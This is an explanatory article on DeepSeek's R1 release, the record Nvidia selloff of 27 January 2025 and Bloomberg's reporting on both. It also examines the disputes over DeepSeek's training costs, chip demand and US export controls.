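# Bloomberg's coverage of DeepSeek's R1 and the January 2025 Nvidia selloff

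## The R1 release, the Nvidia selloff and Bloomberg's first reports

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial-intelligence company based in Hangzhou, released the language model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 rivalled the best American systems on tests of mathematics and science and cost users far less. On Monday 27 January, investors sold shares in companies that supply the AI industry, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion of market value in one day. Bloomberg, the financial news agency, reported this as the largest such loss in US stock-market history. Its later articles contributed to several disputes over how DeepSeek had built its models and what the models meant for the chip business.

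Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He already ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on the predictions of computer models, and High-Flyer funded DeepSeek's research.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its intermediate steps at length before it answers. This makes it more accurate on problems with many steps. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model behind V3, its general language model of December 2024. Much of this training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts it towards attempts that score well. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware could run it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that its scores at release were broadly similar to those of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek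 charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much.

Nvidia designs GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. AI developers need them to produce a model, which is called training, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Nvidia's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years, and by January 2025 those expectations rested mostly on sales of chips for AI data centres. News that a developer can make a first-rate model with far fewer chips can therefore affect Nvidia's value even if no customer has cancelled an order.

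### From V3 to the selloff

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 with a technical report that put its training cost at $5.576 million, counting only the final training run. Taboga cites the Stanford AI Index's estimate of about $79 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. DeepSeek's figure had been public for a month before the selloff.

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when US stock markets were closed for a public holiday. Most of the news about AI spending over the next few days was good for Nvidia. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a $100 billion joint venture to build data centres. On Friday 24 January Meta said it would raise its capital expenditure on AI for the year by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and its shares rose to a record. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that week, Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google's parent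 company, Alphabet, told Bloomberg, "We're probably a year-plus ahead in models." Bloomberg published the remark after the selloff, in *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley's Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025).

By 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how interest in AI news spreads on a social network.

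Nvidia's shares dropped as soon as trading opened that Monday. An early version of Bloomberg's story, carried by The Edge Malaysia, reported a fall of as much as 13% and a loss of about $465 billion in market value, which it already called a record. Shortly after one o'clock in New York, Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), a report from news agency AFP, put the fall at more than 15% and the loss above $500 billion. Bloomberg's final version, *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, gave the figures most later accounts repeat: a fall of 17%, Nvidia's steepest since March 2020, and a loss of $589 billion. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of about $279 billion in September 2024, when its shares fell 9%. By Bloomberg's count, Nvidia now accounted for eight of the ten largest one-day losses of market value in the S&P 500,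 the index of large US companies.

Shares in other suppliers to the industry also fell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported drops of more than 10% at the chip designers Arm and Broadcom and at Oracle, which rents out data-centre capacity. Bloomberg put the total loss across technology stocks at almost $1 trillion, so Nvidia accounted for roughly three-fifths of it.

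### The arithmetic, and whether the record stands

Nvidia closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January and at $118.42 on Monday, a fall of $24.20, or 17.0%. With about 24.5 billion shares, Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the figure that several other outlets printed. Bloomberg's $589 billion fits a slightly higher closing price. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), on Investing.com, gave the day's fall as 16.86%, which implies a price of about $118.57 and a loss of $24.05 a share, or $589 billion in total. The two figures probably differ because one uses the price at the moment trading ended and the other uses the official closing price, which the exchange settles slightly later. The $600 billion in some accounts is rounded. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for instance, has "nearly $600bn".

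On Tuesday 28 January Nvidia's shares closed at $128.99, up 8.9%. The rise of $10.57 recovered about 44% of the $24.20 lost on Monday and left the shares 9.6% below Friday's close. Because Tuesday's percentage is measured from Monday's lower close of $118.42, reversing the 17% fall completely would have taken a rise of 20.4%.

Whether a one-day loss sets a record in dollars also depends on the size of the company. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion on the Friday before the selloff, and only a handful of companies have ever been large enough to lose $589 billion in a day. The record became easier to break as Nvidia grew. At its peak value of about $5.8 trillion, on 6 October 2026, a fall of little more than 10% would have broken it.

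In November 2026, Nvidia came close to matching its record one-day loss in market value, set in the DeepSeek selloff. Investors had begun to doubt that AI companies could sustain their spending, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid a scandal. Nvidia had already lost more than $440 billion on 5 November, according to International Business Times' *Magnificent Seven Lost $1 Trillion in Tech Rout* (2026). On 20 November, the day Reuters revealed that the US securities regulator was examining Nvidia's accounting, the shares fell 14%, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). *市值一夜蒸发近5000亿美元！英伟达遭遇重挫 黄仁勋回归变数加大* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), put that day's loss at $492.8 billion. Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion the evening before, almost exactly as much as on the eve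 of the DeepSeek selloff, so the loss stayed below the record because the percentage fall was smaller.

Nvidia's one-day loss on 27 January 2025 was still the largest on record as of late November 2026. Headlines from that month with a larger number refer to a whole week. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, counted a loss of about $901 billion between 16 and 20 November, the most any company had lost in a week. The following Monday Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO and its shares rose 31.5%, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). That took its value to about $4.01 trillion, based on figures in 정's *엔비디아 주가 31% 폭등⋯나스닥 6.5%·S&P500 4.7%↑* (2026). Two days later ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) reported another drop in morning trading, but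 a 7% fall from $4 trillion is only about $280 billion.

### What investors were reacting to

Investors had a month to read V3's cost figure and four trading days to consider R1 before Nvidia fell that Monday. The timing is odd because, on the usual theory of financial markets, prices reflect public information almost at once.

Part of the answer is that the cost figure meant less by itself. A cheap model that trails the leaders is weak evidence of how many chips the leaders need. R1 showed that V3's base could support a model at the level of o1, which made the same few million dollars look like the price of competing with the leaders. This doesn't explain why the selloff came a week after R1's release. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, follows market commentary in saying the reaction was delayed until data on the app's adoption and outside analyses of the model had circulated.

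The pattern of gains and losses is better evidence than the timing. Taboga compares closing prices on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January, which for US shares gives the change over one trading day.

| Share or index | Change, 24 to 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| World semiconductor companies (Datastream index) | −12.0% |
| US-listed semiconductor companies (SOX index) | −9.1% |
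| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

The losses fell most heavily on companies that sell chips, which fits a fear that demand for computing would fall. Meta, which develops its own models, rose, whereas one would expect it to fall along with Nvidia if investors had mainly concluded that China was overtaking American AI. Meta is also one of the largest buyers of GPUs, so it would gain if good models came to need fewer of them. Alphabet fits this explanation less well, since it also buys and builds computing capacity on a huge scale but lost 4.2%.

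Taboga's comparison with a later release supports the same conclusion, since Nvidia fell far less after a strong Chinese model that was not claimed to be strikingly cheap. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models but was priced nearer to them. The S&P 500 again lost 1.5% over the days around the release, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. Two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%), had the heaviest losses in the comparison.

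Taboga reports raw price changes and presents them as descriptive, so they don't measure DeepSeek's effect on Nvidia's price. A full event study estimates how a share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relation to the market, and attributes only the remainder to the event. Subtracting the Nasdaq 100's 3.0% fall as a rough allowance for the general market leaves 14 percentage points specific to Nvidia, though Nvidia is a large part of that index. Companies were also publishing quarterly results at the time, and in July 2026 a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares made the comparison harder still. The January window also has a selection problem, because it covers the days on which commentators had already seen prices move.

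*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) avoids that problem by fixing its dates in advance. It runs event-study regressions on share returns and US government bond yields around a series of model releases, and dates R1 to 20 January, the day it came out. But pooling many releases is suited to estimating the average market response, and R1's largest effect came a week after its release. The Bluesky study, by contrast, places the peak of public attention on 27 January, but its authors took that date from the app rankings, the press and the market's own reaction, so it cannot show whether the attention caused the selling or resulted from it.

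The most plausible account is that V3's cost figure gave investors a reason to sell, R1 made that figure matter, and the app's sudden popularity determined when they sold, because it showed each investor that all the others had noticed. The pattern of losses provides decent support for the first two parts. The third is conjecture, but it fits the dates.

### What each kind of Bloomberg article can establish

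Bloomberg's articles on DeepSeek rest on different kinds of evidence. Its report of the selloff is mostly market data, which anyone can check against the closing prices, as above. In the same article, its reporters made a judgement about the cause, attributing the plunge to investors' worry about DeepSeek. They quoted analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who had written of concerns that DeepSeek "could be a disruptor to the current AI business model". The quotation is evidence that the worry was current among professionals that day, but it cannot establish how much of the $589 billion fall the worry accounts for.

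The next day's explainers and features gathered what people in the industry knew or believed. Bloomberg's *All About DeepSeek and Its Lower-Cost AI Model* (2025) described models on a par with the best chatbots "at seemingly a fraction of their development cost". The word "seemingly" was warranted because the cost figures came from DeepSeek itself. Readers can at least weigh a speaker's interests when such an article quotes a named person, as with Porat, who spoke at Davos for a competitor of DeepSeek.

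Bloomberg also published exclusives based on unnamed sources. Within days it reported that US officials were looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, and that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI's systems. Readers cannot question such sources or judge their motives. If the sources are reliable, these reports establish that the inquiries were under way, but not whether the suspicions behind them were correct. Determining that requires later on-the-record statements, official findings or court documents.

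Investors and analysts then disagreed over whether cheap training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied on the day of the selloff that inference still needs large numbers of its GPUs. In Washington, people argued over whether DeepSeek's success meant that export controls, the US rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced chips to China, had failed. On 29 January, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had copied abilities from OpenAI's models through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

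## Whether cheap training meant less demand for Nvidia's chips

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January were comparing DeepSeek's training cost, about $5.6 million, with what American companies had said about theirs. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, a commentary by the market-research firm Creative Strategies, cites two such remarks. Asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered, "It's more than that." Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, put the cost of current models at $100 million and that of some then in training nearer $1 billion. Bloomberg reported that technology executives at Davos had been stressing the need for more data centres only the week before the selloff. If a few million dollars could buy a comparable model, plans to build them looked excessive, and so did the chip sales that investors expected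 to follow. Bloomberg that day also quoted Jefferies analysts who had a similar worry about the industry's whole business model.

The comparison is just as striking in GPU hours, which don't depend on an assumed price. In December 2024 the programmer and blogger Willison noted that training V3 had taken 2.788 million GPU hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, had taken 30.84 million, about 11 times as many. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that this level of ability was supposed to need clusters of about 16,000 GPUs, and that companies were by then building clusters of around 100,000.

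People who thought the selloff was a mistake gave several reasons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the cost figure covered only a fraction of what DeepSeek had spent. UBS analysts thought V3 only continued an existing fall in costs. Nvidia said inference would still need GPUs. Others argued that cheaper AI would increase use enough for chip sales to grow.

### What the $5.6 million covers

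DeepSeek published the figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), calculating it by multiplying the hours its chips ran by a rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules for China. DeepSeek used the same method for R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

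| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training (learning to predict text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
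| **R1's further training, total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Training took 2,788,000 chip hours, or about 57 days with all of them running. Most of that time went to pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 180,000 chip hours per trillion.

The $2 hourly rental price is an assumption. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so $5.576 million is what someone else might have paid to rent the chips for those 57 days. Right after giving the total, DeepSeek says it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see whether it was helping.) The table also has no line for salaries or for the early R1-type model whose reasoning ability DeepSeek transferred to V3 during post-training. US agencies later objected that the figure also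 omits the cost of data distilled from American models.

The $5.6 million figure is therefore for V3, and in January 2025 DeepSeek had given no cost for R1. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought the omission was deliberate, because R1 must have needed a lot of computing and a figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than people supposed. The research group Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million, based on the training method DeepSeek had described. The largest unknown in its estimate was the number of practice problems per training step. DeepSeek eventually reported less than a third of that cost, having used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. If those numbers are right, the suspicion of a large hidden cost was wrong, at least for the final runs.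 DeepSeek again left out preparatory work, in this case experiments on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

V3's training and R1's further training together cost $5.87 million. The $294,000 figure covers only about the last 5% of the chip time behind R1, so it is not the full cost of a reasoning model. It still revived the original argument. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented publication in a peer-reviewed journal as a vindication of DeepSeek and a rebuke to the large companies' spending.

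Outsiders can partly check the V3 figure. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a small part of its network: 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI compared this with what 2,048 H800s could do at full speed in the time DeepSeek reported and found that the chips would have been working at about 23% of their capacity, an unremarkable rate. It concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for such a model, and saw no evidence of underreporting. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million GPU hours for V3, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's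 figure for the amount of training data, and a larger dataset would have needed proportionately more chip time. The parameter count is more reliable because anyone can check it in the published model.

The same arithmetic explains most of the gap with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 does, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Its training also took about 11 times as many GPU hours, though the close match is partly luck because the two companies used different chips and methods. Other developers could make a similar saving by using only some of a model's parameters for each token.

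### What DeepSeek spent altogether

Patel and colleagues gave the highest estimates of DeepSeek's resources. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more of the weaker H20s on order. They put the total capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. How DeepSeek got the chips is part of a separate dispute over export controls.

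SemiAnalysis estimated these numbers from its own model of chip supply, not from DeepSeek's accounts. The server figure has also changed, since OODA Loop, a technology news site, quoted it from the same analysis as about $1.3 billion. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, its parent hedge fund, which used some of them for trading.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict the V3 figure. A company could own 50,000 GPUs and train V3 on 4% of them. All 50,000 together would provide 2.788 million GPU hours in less than two and a half days. The estimate does show how much spending the rental method leaves out. At SemiAnalysis's average of $32,000 per GPU, buying 2,048 GPUs with their servers would cost about $66 million, more than ten times the reported cost of the run.

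How other companies divide their computing budgets is a better guide to the cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the research budgets that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name abroad), disclosed when they listed on the stock market. They estimated the cost of the final training runs from the size of the companies' models. Final runs made up 22.6% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI was 9.6%. Applied to DeepSeek's $5.87 million, these shares imply a total of between $26 million and $61 million. This is a rough guess because DeepSeek was not one of the three companies, the shares have wide error margins, and DeepSeek was also paying for other models. Still, it suggests that "a few million dollars" understates the cost of developing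 V3 and R1 by a factor of five or ten, before any salaries.

Hassabis made the same criticism on Bloomberg Television on 10 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025) reported the interview for Bloomberg. Hassabis called the idea that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" and said that it seemed to have reported only the final training round. He was right about that, but DeepSeek had said so itself in December. The exaggeration came from later accounts, including Bloomberg's article, which attaches the $5.6 million to the model that had "shocked the world" the month before, R1, and switches between the cost of training a model and the cost of developing one. Hassabis also said that Google's Gemini models were more efficient than DeepSeek's, adding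 "We just don't talk about it very much," but he gave no numbers and was speaking for a competitor.

The criticism invalidates any comparison between $5.6 million and a company's annual budget for data centres, which pays for many training runs, for research and for inference. It is a much weaker objection to the comparison with Llama, which sets one final training run against another. On that measure DeepSeek had needed far fewer chips, so an investor could accept everything Hassabis said and still wonder how many GPUs Meta would buy next time.

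### Whether the saving was a surprise

UBS's *Staying positive on AI after big tech results*, published the week of the selloff, answers that question by judging V3 to be in line with an existing trend. It estimates that the cost of training a language model falls by about 75% a year. Patel and colleagues cited an equivalent rate, a fourfold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of ability, and noted that Amodei thought the fall could be as much as tenfold.

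V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At UBS's rate of decline, 75% a year, training costs would have fallen by a factor of about 11 in that time, from the Stanford AI Index's $79 million for GPT-4 to about $7 million. V3 cost somewhat less than that and was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of UBS's trend, but not far ahead. GPT-4's cost is the least certain part of this calculation, because Altman's remark implies a higher figure and nobody outside OpenAI knows what either figure includes.

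Patel and colleagues also concluded from the trend that competition determines how much developers spend on training, and that greater efficiency gets them a better model for the same budget. Costs had fallen for years, and developers had responded by training more capable models at a higher total cost each time.

R1's low price to users doesn't necessarily mean that it needed fewer GPUs to run. Epoch AI attributed most of the 27-fold gap between R1's price and OpenAI's to OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. A price cut that comes out of a developer's margin hurts OpenAI, but it doesn't change the number of GPUs needed per answer.

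### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because steam power became worth using in more places. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and after the selloff many people applied it to GPUs.

Whether total demand for chips rises or falls depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose the chip time needed for a given piece of AI work falls to a quarter, and the price falls with it. Total demand for chip time then halves if people use twice as much AI, stays the same if they use four times as much, and doubles if they use eight times as much. In general, if *c* is the chip time per unit of work and use varies as *c*^(−ε), total chip time varies as *c*^(1−ε), so it rises when *c* falls only if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is greater than 1. That isn't guaranteed,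 since people don't keep spending more on goods like lighting or salt without limit as they get cheaper.

Nvidia's narrower claim about inference was correct but incomplete. Reasoning models such as R1 use extra GPU time to write out their steps for every answer, but DeepSeek had also made inference more efficient. According to Patel and colleagues, its method for compressing the model's working memory of a conversation cut that memory by about 93%, which reduced the hardware needed for each query.

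Patel and colleagues called the Jevons argument "overhyped" but closer to reality than the fear of a glut. Their one piece of direct evidence was that DeepSeek's models had already raised demand enough to affect the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. But this evidence covers only a few days of unusual excitement, when many companies were trying out a model that anyone could download.

### What happened to demand

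Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year began on the day of the selloff. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for that year, up 65% from about $131 billion the year before. Growth then accelerated. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Revenue for that quarter and the one before totalled $212 billion, almost as much as in all of fiscal 2026.

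Nvidia's customers raised their budgets too. Two weeks after the selloff, Sun and Mackenzie reported that Alphabet still planned to spend $75 billion on capital projects in 2025. UBS expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $280 billion that year, an increase of 25%. They spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, far more than UBS had expected. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

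The share price took longer to recover. Nvidia closed above its pre-selloff price of $142.62 again in the second week of June 2025, after a general market fall in April over US tariffs had set it back. The shares did not crash again when DeepSeek released V4, the successor to V3, in April 2026. *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026) described a 9.26% drop in November 2026 as Nvidia's steepest one-day fall since January 2025, so any one-day fall around V4's release must have been smaller.

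Share prices are a poor gauge of demand for chips. By 11 November 2026, Nvidia's shares had fallen 27% from their October record. *Drop for Nvidia's stock weighs on US market after Huang's resignation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The New Indian Express, linked the fall to doubts about Jensen Huang's future as chief executive. On 17 November, the company announced that its revenue had doubled.

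The prediction that cheap models would soon shrink chip sales was therefore wrong, but that doesn't mean cheap models made sales grow. According to Fortune (2026), Huang credited "incredible compute demand" in February 2026 to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, which had become useful to businesses. Agents depend partly on lower costs, since a task that takes millions of tokens is affordable only if tokens are cheap, but they also depend on models being more capable than those of early 2025. Some of the spending had nothing to do with DeepSeek, as Meta and the Stargate partners had announced their plans before the selloff. Isolating the effect of price would require knowing how much more people used a model of fixed quality as it became cheaper, and how many GPUs that use required. Company revenue and capital budgets combine this effect with those of better models,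 competition between developers and easy financing. The Jevons argument is compatible with everything that happened after January 2025, but it is also possible that efficiency reduced the chips needed for each task and other causes more than made up for it.

Rising sales also do not refute the sellers' claim that the planned spending was excessive, because companies can keep buying chips for years before they find out whether the chips pay for themselves. Huang, whose company sells the chips, answered that "compute is revenues", meaning that AI companies cannot earn more without more chips. Investors questioned the spending again in November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). This time no cheap new model had prompted their doubts. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia faces $470 billion two-day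 wipeout, $1.7 trillion in market cap erased* noted that Nvidia's shares had begun to fall before the scandal around Huang.

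## Whether China had caught up and US chip controls had failed

R1 also started an argument about US policy. American officials had spent more than two years trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China, yet a Chinese company had now come close to the best American models. The officials wanted to slow China's chip industry and, in the words of Bloomberg's *US probing if DeepSeek got Nvidia chips from firms in Singapore*, to stop Beijing "accessing AI that could give the country a military edge".

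### How the rules changed

| Date | US decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales to China of chips above set limits on both calculating speed and the speed of links between chips | Nvidia can't sell the H100 in China and designs the H800 |
| October 2023 | Drops the link-speed condition and restricts sales to more than 40 other countries | Nvidia must stop selling the H800 in China and designs the H20 |
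| January 2025 | Requires licences for large shipments to most of the world | The Trump administration withdraws the rule in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | H20 sales to China stop |
| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25% | Beijing holds up deliveries |
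| November 2026 | Requires licences for data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese developers lose much of their access to rented Nvidia chips |

Nvidia designed the H800 to fall outside the 2022 rule, which covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and link speed. The H800 kept the H100's calculating speed for AI work but cut its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave fast chips idle. Officials closed this gap a year after the rule. The H20, Nvidia's next chip designed to stay within the limits, calculates much more slowly than the H800 but has fast memory, which makes it weak for training and good for inference.

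The January 2025 rule was meant to stop resale through third countries. The 2023 list had included most of the Middle East and some of Southeast Asia, but not Singapore. Under the new rule, shipments to Singapore of fewer than about 1,700 processors needed only a notification, and larger ones needed a licence.

By late 2026 Beijing was also keeping Nvidia's chips out. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it received some US licences. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry* reports that Beijing had ordered companies to buy Chinese chips and told customs officers to block H200s at the border.

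### What R1 implied about the controls

In its story on the selloff, Bloomberg inferred that Chinese engineers had worked around the chip bans by making better use of limited hardware. V3's design supports this. The H800's weakness is its slow links, and DeepSeek's technical report describes software written to cope with them. This software overlaps communication with calculation so that chips rarely wait for data, and it sends each token to at most four of the cluster's servers. If scarcity makes engineers more efficient, tighter rules may reduce American companies' sales without giving the United States much of a lead. The same argument applies to chip-making. Tom's Hardware reported that a Huawei chairman had thanked Washington because the controls had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own technology. Jensen Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest, has long opposed the bans,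 arguing that selling American chips widely extends American influence.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published days after the selloff, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that he thought R1 was little evidence of whether the controls worked, because they were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, the United States' lead would then depend on whether China could get that many. He also explained why R1 had come so close to o1. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought large gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. He expected this period to end quickly as developers began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.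 Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter controls, but his argument doesn't depend on private information.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet An Yong, which MR Online published in translation, Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice again because their models learned less from the same data. V3, released five months later, removed much of that inefficiency but did not increase DeepSeek's supply of chips.

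Amodei and Liang disagree about how short of chips DeepSeek was. Liang's account implies that the controls had held the company back significantly by January 2025. Amodei thought that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its efficiency. His view weakens the claim that scarcity led DeepSeek to economise, but it also implies that the controls had done little to hold the company back by then.

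Howard Lutnick, President Trump's choice to run the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, told senators at his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and "found their ways around" the rules. He offered no evidence in the remarks Bloomberg quoted. The best case for his view is that evasion was easy, because a buyer in a country outside the 2023 restrictions could legally order chips banned from sale to China and send them on. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia had never been allowed to sell in China.

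If engineers overcame the controls through efficiency, stricter enforcement would achieve little. If DeepSeek relied on smuggled chips, enforcement is what the controls lacked.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek says it trained both V3 and R1 on H800s. Nvidia could legally sell H800s in China until October 2023, and chips last for years, so DeepSeek could have stocked up before the ban and used those chips for both models. If so, R1 shows that the 2022 rule was badly designed but provides almost no evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it.

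SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of several kinds in total, which raises more suspicion. Amodei inferred that the H800s had probably shipped before the ban, that the H20s were legal, and that any H100s must have been smuggled. He took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, since a company free to choose would have bought only H100s. But the mix is an outside estimate, and Nvidia said at the time that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules.

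Bloomberg reported on 30 January 2025 that White House and FBI officials were trying to find out whether DeepSeek had bought banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The FBI declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the White House did not immediately respond. The day before, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, had asked the national security adviser to consider strict licensing for countries like Singapore. They pointed to Nvidia's sales there, about 20% of the company's revenue.

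Nvidia answered that its accounts list customers by "bill to" rather than "ship to" location. For example, if an American company's Singapore office pays for chips that go to a data centre in Texas, Nvidia counts the sale under Singapore. Nvidia said in its filings that most shipments billed to Singapore went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". Given this explanation, the revenue figure isn't evidence of smuggling, but the explanation doesn't show where the chips went.

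Singapore replied on 1 February with the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025), which put the country's share of Nvidia's revenue at 22% and repeated the company's explanation. The statement added that Nvidia saw no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained restricted products from Singapore. This account of the trade came from Nvidia, not from an independent investigation. The ministry promised to work with US investigators.

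Later that month Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. The broadcaster CNA linked the case to the suspected movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Singapore's law minister said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that investigators did not yet know whether that was their final destination. The charges made the route Bloomberg had described more plausible but did not establish that DeepSeek was the buyer.

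In April 2025 the House China committee said DeepSeek had reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that the US had restricted. In June an unnamed US official told Reuters that the company had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. All these claims depend on unnamed sources or outside estimates. The Blackwell report also concerns a later model, so those chips can't explain R1.

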